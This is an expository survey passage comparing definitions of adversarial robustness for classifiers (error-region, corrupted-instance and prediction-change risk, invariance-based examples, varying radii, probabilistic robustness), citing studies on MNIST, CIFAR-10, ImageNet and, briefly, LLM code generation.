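Gourdeau and colleagues give the extreme example of a parity function, which outputs whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of these bits changes the true label, so an attacker who can flip one bit succeeds on every input, and the parity function has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 even when used as its own classifier. As the radius grows, the corrupted-instance definition increasingly favours classifiers that ignore their input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against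 Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis, notes that once the ball covers the whole space, the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk is a constant function. Under the error-region definition, the classifier with the lowest risk is the true labelling function.

### The case for error region

Diochnos and colleagues argue that only the error-region definition guarantees, without further assumptions, that a successful attack produces a misclassified input. (The strict definition also guarantees this, but they treat it as a hybrid and leave it aside.) Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has zero risk at every radius, and the risk at radius zero is the usual error rate. The guarantee matters to them because they want to prove that any imperfect classifier is open to attack. A theorem that small changes can alter a classifier's answer would not show a flaw in the classifier,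 since the new answer might be correct.

Gourdeau and colleagues argue similarly that an attacker's power should come from finding inputs where the classifier differs from the truth. The 2022 paper on decision lists adds that the learning problems it studies have many inputs near the decision boundary, where requiring a constant answer makes least sense.

The error-region definition is hard to apply because nobody has the true labels of the changed inputs. For a 32-by-32 colour photograph whose values are all at least one grey level from black and white, the ball of pictures within one grey level contains 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. An attacker who uses either of the other definitions can search this ball with the network's gradients and compare each answer with a label that is already known. For an error-region attack, someone would also have to decide what every promising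 picture shows. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the definition as typically not measurable. In theoretical work, Gourdeau and colleagues get round the problem by giving the learner an oracle, an imagined source that reveals whether the classifier errs anywhere in the ball. A learner who can ask for the true label of any string of bits could work this out for such strings, but for real-valued inputs the ball contains infinitely many points, and without further assumptions it isn't clear how anyone could compute the risk.

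The true label c(x') may also not exist for every x'. Diochnos and colleagues mention pictures designed to fool people who have little time to look, and remark that "I do not know" would be a plausible response. A definition that compares h(x') with c(x') needs a rule for such pictures. The strict definition has the same problem, because an attacker must know that c(x') equals c(x).

### A disagreement about purpose

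Liu presents all three definitions but leaves the error-region definition out of the analysis, because the other two are "more natural" and the true class of an input outside the training set is usually not accessible. Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. use the error-region definition by default. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) also uses it, and calls the exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball notions "in some respects contradictory".

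The two sides partly address different questions. Liu studies how accuracy on clean inputs relates to accuracy on perturbed ones, and quantities that can be estimated from data help with this. Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prove theorems about what attackers and learners can do in principle, so they can assume that c is known. Diochnos and colleagues also distinguish what robustness means from how to estimate it, and they accept that prediction change and corrupted instance could serve as approximations when the true label of x' is missing.

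On that view, the error-region definition specifies what counts as a failure, and a corrupted-instance test is a way to find failures. The test is accurate as long as the true label is constant in the ball. The 2023 thesis concludes that the choice of definition should depend on the learning problem, which seems right. But anyone who measures corrupted-instance risk at a large radius and reports it as a rate of mistakes should give some evidence that the true labels haven't changed.

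### What attacks and benchmarks use

Most practical work uses prediction change for single inputs and corrupted instance for whole test sets, as Wang and colleagues also describe. DeepFool, exact solvers, Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing all use prediction change, since they compare the new answer with the classifier's original one. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks fit both definitions if the target differs from both the network's original answer and the true label.

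Projected gradient descent and adversarial training both use the original image's label, so they follow the corrupted-instance definition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this form of the min-max problem ubiquitous. Robust accuracy also uses the original label, both as Salvatore and colleagues define it and as RobustBench estimates it. Certified accuracy combines a certificate under the prediction-change definition with a check against the original label.

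For accurate networks, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions give only modestly different risks. Taken at face value, MeanSparse's L∞ results on CIFAR-10 give a corrupted-instance risk of 24.7 per cent and an ordinary error rate of 6.4 per cent, so the prediction-change risk must be between 18.3 and 24.7 per cent.

None of these tests measures the same network's error-region risk, which could be higher or lower. Truth proximity is not a safe assumption even at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels. A network that correctly recognises what such an image now shows fails the benchmark.

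## Can a classifier be too insensitive?

When an attack alters an image so much that it no longer fits its original label, a network that keeps its answer passes the standard benchmark but is wrong. Such an image is an invariance-based adversarial example, a term from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Their definition requires

G(x') = G(x) and c(x') ≠ c(x),

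where G can be the classifier's final answer, its logits or the output of an inner layer. The definition sets no limit on the distance between x and x'.

Without such a limit, one misclassified picture can be an example of either failure. Suppose a network labels a picture of a dog "cat". The network was too sensitive if the attacker made the picture from another picture of a dog, which the network had recognised, and too insensitive if the attacker made it from a picture of a cat.

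### Different pictures with the same logits

An ordinary network discards information at every layer, so it is hard to tell what it ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet network in which every step can be reversed. It turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. Of these, 1,000 are the logits, and the rest have no effect on the classification. They combined the logits from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a new picture. The new picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

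The network was about as accurate as common designs. Its error rate was 29.5 per cent, between VGG19's 28.7 and ResNet-18's 30.4. Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152, using gradients to match the logits approximately, and found the same failure. Many inputs must share the same logits, because a picture has 150,528 values and the network outputs only 1,000 logits. More surprisingly, these inputs include nearly natural pictures of quite different things.

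Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this insensitivity to the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy trains a network to predict the training labels, and once a few features are enough for that, the network has little reason to use the others. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs the main network doesn't use as logits, while training the main network to make this prediction impossible. The information about the label then has to go into the logits.

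*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) presents a gradient-free search for such failures. It looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but produce the same response in one chosen unit of the network. The same search produces ordinary adversarial examples when the two goals are reversed.

### A nearly perfect classifier with both faults

A constant classifier is the extreme case of insensitivity, but a classifier that makes almost no errors on test data can also be too insensitive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, used points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier decides which sphere a point is on by computing its distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates and comparing the result with a threshold.

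Leaving out coordinates can only make the computed distance smaller, so the classifier never misclassifies an inner point as an outer one. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until enough of its length lies in the ten ignored coordinates to change the classifier's answer, even though the true label stays the same. An attacker can also start with a point on the inner sphere and increase its ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, which changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. This takes a move of √(1.3² − 1²), or about 0.83, if those coordinates were zero at first. Ordinary attacks fail on the inner sphere and invariance-based attacks fail on the outer one, so a tester who tries only one kind can miss the fault.

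### Changing a digit for human readers

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for invariance-based examples inside the balls that researchers use to test robustness. They added three conditions to the definition: x' must lie within distance ε of x, the network must classify x correctly, and x' must still have a recognisable label. Without a distance limit, an attacker with a picture of an 8 could submit a different digit that the network misclassifies as an 8.

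The researchers used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at large radii. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training digits of other classes, then searched them for one close to the original. For a small L0 change, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some of the clusters. For an L∞ change, it moved every pixel towards the other digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

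Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of people agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 per cent agreed on the other two.

| Change | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels | program | 55% |
| L∞, 0.3 | program | 21% |
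| L∞, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the relabelled digits from the program. The next table gives the percentage of digits on which each network's label matched the people's.

| Network | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ radius 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
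| Adversarially trained, L2 radius 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
| Binary-ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |

Binary-ABS is a defence that first rounds every pixel to black or white. If a black pixel's value rises from 0 to 0.4, a person sees a grey mark, but the defence rounds it back to 0. Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60 per cent at radius 0.4 on the usual test, which uses the original labels.

The undefended network also did badly on the L∞ changes, so robust training is responsible for only part of the failure. The samples are also small. At radius 0.3 there were only 21 relabelled digits, so the difference between 33 per cent and zero is seven digits. But every defended network, including two left out of the table, did worse than the undefended one in every column.

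One network had a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at L∞ radius 0.4. On all 100 of the program's digits at that radius, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. People had relabelled 37 per cent of the first set and 88 per cent of the second, so a network that never changed its answer would have scored about as well. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which was often no longer right.

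### The effect of the training radius

Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the radius, the less often the network's labels matched people's labels on the relabelled digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 matched them less often than the undefended network did.

Robust training stops helping near the training radius, but the insensitivity extends beyond it. A network trained at a radius of 0.2 classified only 6 per cent of digits correctly under an ordinary attack at 0.3, and none at 0.4. It was still more insensitive than the undefended network on the relabelled digits at those distances.

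Rotating and shifting the training digits before perturbing them brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

Robust training seems to reduce insensitivity of another kind. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding by Engstrom and others that, for robust networks, it is hard to find two images with different true labels and nearly the same logits. The reversible network failed in this way, giving nearly the same logits to images with different true labels. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Most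 of the generated images still looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

These findings don't contradict the MNIST experiment, which leaves out images that people can't label. A robust network may give fewer confident answers to meaningless images and still keep the same answer when a small stroke turns a 3 into a 5.

### A feature that is more robust than the true label

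A network that ignores such strokes can still do well on MNIST test data, because the dataset consists of centred, straightened digits and the altered ones hardly ever occur in it. Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple model in which this happens. Each input starts from a hidden value z, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and has d + 2 coordinates:

- The first coordinate is z/2, and its sign is the true label.
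- The second is +1 or −1. In the world at large it matches z little more often than chance, but in the collected data, which someone has cleaned, it matches z with probability above 1 − α/2 for some small α.
- The other d coordinates are noisy numbers with an average of z/√d.

A classifier that outputs the sign of the second coordinate is right on more than 95 per cent of the collected data when α = 0.1 (ignoring a small number of wrong labels, which the model also allows). To change its answer, an attacker must move the second coordinate by at least 1, so its robust accuracy at L∞ radius 0.99 is also above 95 per cent. But the true label changes once the first coordinate has moved by just over 0.5, so at radius 0.99 the attacker can always reach an input on which the classifier is wrong.

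The most accurate classifier on the collected data is instead too sensitive. It nearly always gives the true label, but it puts some weight on every noisy coordinate. Moving each of them by an amount of order 1/√d is enough to change its answer. With 10,000 such coordinates, that amount is of order 0.01.

The classifier that outputs the sign of the first coordinate is always correct, because that sign is the true label, and it has neither fault. But an attacker can change the true label of every input at radius 0.99, so the classifier's standard robust accuracy there is zero, and anyone who chose between classifiers by this measure would reject it.

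Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels in a digit as a real example of an overly robust feature. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good sign of an 8, even after L∞ changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

### Why one radius does not fit every input

Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the distance from x to the nearest input with a different recognisable label. If the test radius is larger than ε*(x), a network that is robust at x must be wrong somewhere within that radius. If the radius is smaller, the network may still fail on harmless changes larger than the radius. Since ε*(x) varies between inputs, any single radius will usually be too large for some and too small for others.

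*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an example with four points in the plane. On the left, the points (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels and are 0.2 apart. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) have different labels and are 1.1 apart. A horizontal boundary at height 1 passes 0.1 from the lower right-hand point, while a boundary that bends upwards on the right could stay 0.55 from both points there. A test at radius 0.1 gives both boundaries a perfect score. At radius 0.5, no classifier can pass on both left-hand points, because the balls of that radius around them overlap.

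If the radius is too large, a robustness test can even favor a classifier that makes mistakes. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) considers two points with different labels that are a distance of 1 apart. At radius 1, the ball around each point contains the other. A classifier that labels both points correctly therefore fails the test at both, while one that gives both the same label passes at one of them.

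Whether a change alters the true label also depends on its direction. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' illustrations, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label. Finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem, because a classifier could then store one example of each class and give every other input the label of the nearest example. A robustness test needs a much weaker condition, since the inputs in a small ball can all share a label even if the distance is a poor guide further away.

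### Are the usual radii small enough?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustness need not reduce accuracy. As part of that argument, they measured the L∞ distances between differently labelled images. These are the smallest distances they found, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images from two of the datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

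| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance between differently labelled images is more than twice the usual radius, so the balls around them don't overlap. Yang and colleagues caution that they measured the datasets and not the whole distribution of possible images.

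A more basic problem with using these distances to defend the usual radii is that they don't locate the point where people would start to see something else. They only rule out one image in the dataset serving as an attack on another. An L∞ distance of 0.212 means that two CIFAR-10 images differ by at least 54 grey levels in at least one of their 3,072 values, and almost any two unrelated photographs differ that much, even if both show cats. On MNIST, no two training images with different labels are within 0.737 of each other, yet people relabelled 21 per cent of the program's digits after a change of only 0.3.

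*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that even when classes are separated, an image can be closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class.

Human studies are therefore better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and point out that some defences had aimed for robustness at 32/255. At the usual 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels, using a small human study of the images that fooled their best network. Those that no longer fit their labels would be invariance-based examples for a network that kept its original answer, but this network changed its answer on all of them.

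Tramèr and colleagues had predicted that their trade-off would appear on harder datasets once networks became robust enough. The CIFAR-10 result fits this prediction, because whether an adversarial image fools people depends on which network was attacked to make it. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, images made by attacking robust networks can fool people who have plenty of time to look, while those made by attacking ordinary networks fool people only when they have little time. They cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others that found this on ImageNet with small L2 changes.

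Other ImageNet evidence is harder to interpret. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people accepted 22.01 per cent of the labels that networks gave to adversarial images. The object the network named was often easy to find in the picture. In such cases the attack may have changed nothing that people see, since a photograph can show two objects while the dataset allows only one label. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had been perturbed, at radii from 1/255 to 8/255. This measures whether people notice a change, but they can notice a change that doesn't affect which object the image shows.

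On this evidence, an L∞ radius of 8/255 is small enough for most CIFAR-10 images but not all. The studies don't establish whether the usual L∞ radii for ImageNet are small enough.

### Radii that vary by input

One response is to keep a single radius but choose it from the data. Chowdhury and Urner define the margin rate as the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point where the most accurate possible classifier gives a different answer. If the margin rate at r is 1 per cent, the classifier with the best robust accuracy at r has an ordinary error rate at most one percentage point above the minimum. But they also construct a distribution for which, at a slightly larger radius, the most robust and the most accurate classifiers give different answers on half of all inputs.

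They therefore prefer a radius that adapts to each input. A classifier should be right at x and should keep its answer in every ball around x in which the most accurate classifier keeps its own. Nobody has that classifier, so in practice they set

radius at x = a × (distance from x to the nearest example with a different label),

with a no larger than ½, so that balls with different labels never overlap. In the four-point example with a = ½, the radius is 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. To train with these radii, one can draw random points from each ball and give them the label of its centre.

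Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained in this way still approaches perfect accuracy if every input has a definite label. The number of examples their guarantee requires includes a factor of 3ⁿ · n^(n/2), where n is the number of coordinates in each input. This factor is about 6 billion for just ten coordinates, so the theorem gives no practical assurance for images. Their experiments use synthetic data.

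Kim and colleagues keep a fixed ε but allow the attacker to move x only to points that are closer to x than to any other example. These regions never overlap, so ε can grow without limit. When ε is less than half the smallest distance between examples, the test is the same as the usual one. With unlimited ε, the best classifier on the training data copies the label of the nearest example. The test then measures agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose quality is limited by the distance it uses.

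Both proposals prevent examples in a dataset from requiring different labels for the same point, but neither checks how people would label the points between examples. Tramèr and colleagues' relabelled digits are such points. A test digit in MNIST is at least 0.812 from any differently labelled training digit, so with a = ½ Chowdhury and Urner's rule gives it an L∞ radius of at least 0.4. A digit that people relabel after a change of 0.3 lies inside that ball, where the rule requires the old label. Kim and colleagues' test also requires the old label if ε is at least 0.3, because the altered digit is still closer to the original than to any training digit of another class. Adding the relabelled digits to the dataset, with their new labels, would shrink the regions around the originals, but someone would have to find and label them first.

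## Which changes should a robust function ignore?

The proposals for a varying radius still require the right answer at every point of a region, even points that are unlikely to occur. But if the changes come from noise rather than an attacker, a user may be satisfied with a function that answers correctly after nearly all of them. The proposals also still measure nearness by comparing pixel values, although moving a picture sideways by a few pixels can be a large change by any of the usual distances without changing what the picture shows.

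### Every change, or most changes

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier's answer survives a random perturbation δ drawn from a stated distribution:

PR(x) = Pr[ h(x + δ) = h(x) ].

For example, the distribution might raise or lower each pixel value by ε with equal probability. Stefan Webb and others introduced the measure for single inputs in 2018. Wang and colleagues then extended it to a whole classifier by averaging over the data and comparing h(x + δ) with the true label of x.

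Random changes can have far less effect than the worst case. In the linear example with 3,072 weights, the worst perturbation brought the score to zero by changing each value by only about 4 grey levels. Random signs of the same size typically move the score about 55 times less (the square root of 3,072), because most of the contributions cancel. Only one of the 2³⁰⁷² possible sign patterns has the full effect. Even random changes of 74 grey levels leave the answer unchanged about 999 times in 1,000.

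Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version for L2 distance. For a linear classifier on d coordinates, the distance to the boundary along a random direction is on the order of √d times the shortest distance. In the example the shortest distance is 0.90, so reaching the boundary in a random direction takes a change of about 50, while two valid images of this size can be at most 55 apart.

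They also considered an attacker who can combine m random directions freely. The factor is then about √(d/m), which is 10 when m is 1 per cent of d. An attacker can therefore succeed with a small perturbation even when its direction is mostly random.

Fawzi and his co-workers proved a similar result for curved boundaries that are nearly flat. The flatness requirement is strict. For one random direction and a CIFAR-10 image, a ball with a radius of more than 15,000 times the image's shortest distance to the boundary must be able to touch the boundary anywhere, from either side, without crossing it. They nevertheless report that the estimates are accurate for deep networks.

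In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) found the same √d scaling for other kinds of noise, provided that the linear classifier's weights are random. Some such condition is necessary for L∞ changes, because if only one pixel had a nonzero weight, changing every pixel by the same amount in a random direction would be as harmful as the worst-case change half the time.

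### Networks that withstand noise but not attacks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured the gap on trained networks. They used a gradient attack to find a small adversarial perturbation for each image, then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball 2, 5 or 10 times as large. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 made the network misclassify it. For CIFAR-10 they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the table gives medians over several pairs. All figures are percentages of test or validation images.

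| | CIFAR-10 pairs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 95.80 | 70.8 | 66.52 |
| Images vulnerable to the attack | 89.96 | 94.2 | 97.07 |
| Of these, vulnerable to noise 2 times as large | 0.17 | – | – |
| 5 times as large | 2.57 | – | – |
| 10 times as large | 40.57 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

A tester who tried 2,000 random changes on each ImageNet picture, each up to ten times as large as a successful attack, would have missed at least 97 per cent of the vulnerable pictures. Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

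The CIFAR-10 networks were less resistant to noise than that theory predicts. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the nearest point on it, noise ten times as large as the attack's perturbation would cross the boundary only once or twice in 100 million draws, so 2,000 draws would almost never reveal a failure. In fact, 2,000 draws revealed a failure for two images in five. Either the boundary bends at that scale or the attack often missed the nearest adversarial example.

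In further CIFAR-10 experiments, Sutton and his co-workers found that training with even large random perturbations left networks about as easy to attack, and accuracy fell sharply. Randomised smoothing also uses noise, but its certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the original network.

### Definitions between the two extremes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, put a tolerance ρ into the definition. Their classifier fails at x only if

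Pr[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ,

where y is the true label of x. With ρ = 0.01, it must be right on at least 99 per cent of the perturbations. With ρ = 0 it may be wrong only on a set of perturbations that has probability zero, which is almost the worst-case requirement.

Earlier, in 2021, Rice and others proposed taking a q-norm of the loss over all perturbations. This is the average when q is 1, and it approaches the maximum as q grows. Robey and colleagues object that it is unclear what a particular value of q means for robustness, whereas ρ is easy to interpret.

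Tolerating even a tiny fraction of failures makes the requirement much weaker, though. Suppose the noise is uniform over an L2 ball of radius ε, the boundary is flat, and the input passes if no more than a fraction ρ of the ball lies across the boundary. The worst-case definition requires the input to be at least ε from the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a distance of about 0.04ε is enough with ρ at 1 per cent, and about 0.09ε is enough with ρ at one in a million. These distances are small because nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre.

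Robey and his co-workers trained such a classifier by drawing random perturbations of each image and minimising the average loss over the fraction ρ with the highest loss. They compared it with other networks on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise within an L∞ radius of 8/255 and a PGD attack at the same radius.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Right on 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
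|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Their network does best under noise and loses almost no ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can fool it on nearly every image. On this evidence, calling the method a compromise between average and worst-case robustness is misleading, at least at the tolerance they chose for the table. However, they report that training with a smaller ρ raises accuracy under attack and lowers ordinary accuracy.

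Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, connect probabilistic robustness to the loss that networks already minimise. They state their result in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

PR(x) ≥ 1 − (average loss on random perturbations of x) / (smallest loss at which h can fail).

Probabilistic robustness (PR) here compares the classifier's answer with the true label. With cross-entropy, the classifier is always right when the loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.05 on noisy copies therefore guarantees that at least 92 per cent of them get the right label. The training method samples perturbations that an attacker would favour, then gives the most damaging ones the least weight. If the weights were exact, this would be equivalent to reducing the average loss on random noise. The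 method is reported to improve PR consistently.

### When nobody knows the noise

All these measures need a noise distribution, and a camera or a scanner does not come with one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace the single distribution with a set of admissible ones and take the lowest score that any of them gives:

NPPR(x) = inf over D in the set of Pr[ h(x + δ) = y ], with δ drawn from D.

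The new measure can't be higher than the score for any one distribution in the set, or lower than the worst-case score. If the set includes distributions that always return the same perturbation, the new measure equals the worst-case one, because one of those distributions can repeat a successful attack. The measure therefore depends heavily on which distributions are in the set.

To estimate it, they train a small network to produce the most damaging noise it can from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 16/255, the scores were 97.21 per cent under uniform noise, 95.28 under Gaussian noise and 76.29 under the learned noise. Under AutoAttack the score was zero. (All are shares of the images that the network classified correctly to begin with.)

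These results qualify a 2019 finding by Wang and colleagues that robustness to one kind of noise carries over well to others, so a designer need not know the exact distribution. The uniform and Gaussian scores fit this finding, since they are only two points apart. The learned noise is different because the method starts with a small pattern and enlarges it, so neighbouring pixels tend to move together and their effects cancel less.

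The estimate is also less cautious than its purpose requires. Noise that may depend on the image and its label should do at least as much damage as noise that depends on neither. But in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, the network scored 76.27 per cent against noise that could depend on them and 73.25 per cent against noise that could not. The search evidently missed the most damaging distribution in the first case, so the true minimum is lower than the reported figure.

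### With and without an attacker

A probabilistic score of 99.9 per cent gives little security against an attacker with access to the weights, who can often use a single gradient to find a change that millions of random draws would miss. It may not even protect against an attacker who guesses at random. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent.

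In many settings, though, nobody is trying to cause a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a network that diagnoses disease from scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. One version of the network withstands every small change on 80 per cent of the scans, but noise often fools it on the other 20 per cent. Another withstands 95 per cent of random perturbations overall, but withstands every small change on far fewer scans. The first has the better worst-case score but could misdiagnose many more patients. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, whose designers can't rule out every failure but need failures to be rare enough. They present their measure as a complement to adversarial risk.

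This seems right if the noise in the test resembles the noise in use. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested a ResNet-18 on microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. It classified 90.68 per cent of the clean images correctly. The score was 77.03 per cent when they altered the colour saturation, 66.03 when the image was out of focus and 40.20 under motion blur. A ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but scored only 40.74 under motion blur. Independent noise on each pixel would not have revealed this weakness, since blur changes groups of pixels together.

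### What counts as near

Rotations and shifts show most clearly that the usual distances can be large even when an image still shows the same thing. When a white stroke on a black background moves one pixel sideways, some pixels change by almost their full range. The L∞ distance is close to 1, far outside the radius of 0.3 that researchers use on MNIST, but the digit is the same.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that leading image classifiers are vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Adding rotated and shifted pictures to the training data helped relatively little. Training against the worst of these changes, and combining the classifier's predictions on several transformed copies of a picture, helped much more.

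They also found that gradient methods don't reliably find the worst rotation or shift, although these methods work well inside a norm ball. But an attacker hardly needs gradients here, because a rotation and a shift together take only three numbers. Combining 31 angles with five shifts along each axis gives just 775 possibilities to try. Random choice also works far better with three numbers than with 3,072 separate pixel values.

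One could instead look for a distance that agrees with human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw et al., 2020) uses LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the responses they produce inside a trained neural network. The paper cites a 2018 study of human perception showing that norm limits poorly approximate what people perceive as similar. A learned distance may well do better, but networks can respond almost identically to pictures of different things, so two pictures may be close under such a distance without looking alike.

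Attacks on physical objects have different limits. A sticker on a road sign can be any colour, so it can change some pixels completely, but it covers only part of the sign. It also has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. The attacker chooses the sticker but not the view, so the natural measure of success is the probability that the sticker works in a random view. Robustness to these attacks then combines a worst case over stickers with an average over everything the attacker doesn't control.

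The most permissive case is unrestricted changes, where the attacker may submit any input that has a clear correct answer. The original picture then no longer matters, so only the error-region definition, which compares the answer with the true label of the new input, still makes sense. Laidlaw and colleagues mention a 2018 contest on such examples, and a 2020 method that protects against kinds of change it has not seen in training but has to decline to classify some inputs. Because a classifier that always declined would never be wrong, one that may decline must also be scored on how often it does so.

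### Do real attackers face a small limit?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that real attackers are seldom limited to changes with a small norm. Early research studied spammers, who can rewrite most of a message as long as it still sells something, and malware writers, who can add as much to a file as they like if it still runs. Neither has any reason to keep the change too small to see. Someone who wants to get a photograph past a filter can usually crop it, draw on it or take another one.

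They conclude that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for the sake of security should give at least one convincing example of a real system to which those rules apply. A rough outline would do, but they call the attempt the bare minimum. They accept that researchers should think about future threats, but want them to favour situations that already exist.

A defender of the norm ball can reply that it is a minimal test. An attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a classifier that fails when each pixel changes by at most one grey level also fails against that attacker. The ball is also easy to define exactly, which makes proofs and fair comparisons possible. And the demand for a motivating example applies to claims about security, whereas many researchers study small perturbations to find out what networks have learned.

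The reply justifies using the ball to expose weakness, but it gives much less reason to trust a defence that passes the test, because an attacker who is free to rotate the picture need not stay in the ball. Passing can even be a fault when the radius is too large, as it was for the MNIST networks that ignored strokes people could see. Gilmer and colleagues therefore have good reason to object when higher accuracy within a norm ball is presented as protection for a deployed system without specifying who would attack it and how.

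### Text and code

For text, even the minimal test is hard to state. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Counting changed letters or words therefore does not separate harmless changes from harmful ones. The natural requirement is that inputs with the same meaning get equivalent answers:

h(x') is equivalent to h(x) for every x' that means the same as x.

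When the input is text or a program, someone has to judge which other inputs are equivalent to it, and the set of those inputs isn't a ball around the original. If the output is also text or a program, someone has to decide which outputs are equivalent.

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, define robustness for language models that write programs from a description. They use a distance between descriptions to define two quantities. The minimal distance to failure is the distance from the original description to the nearest one on which the model fails. The maximal safe distance is the distance to the furthest description on which the model succeeds, if it also succeeds on every closer one. For pictures with continuous pixel values, the two quantities are equal. For text they can differ, because there may be no descriptions at the distances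 in between. For example, if a model succeeds on variants at distances 1 and 2 and fails on the next one, at distance 3, its maximal safe distance is 2 and its minimal distance to failure is 3. Paul, Zhu and Bayley average both quantities over a set of tasks.

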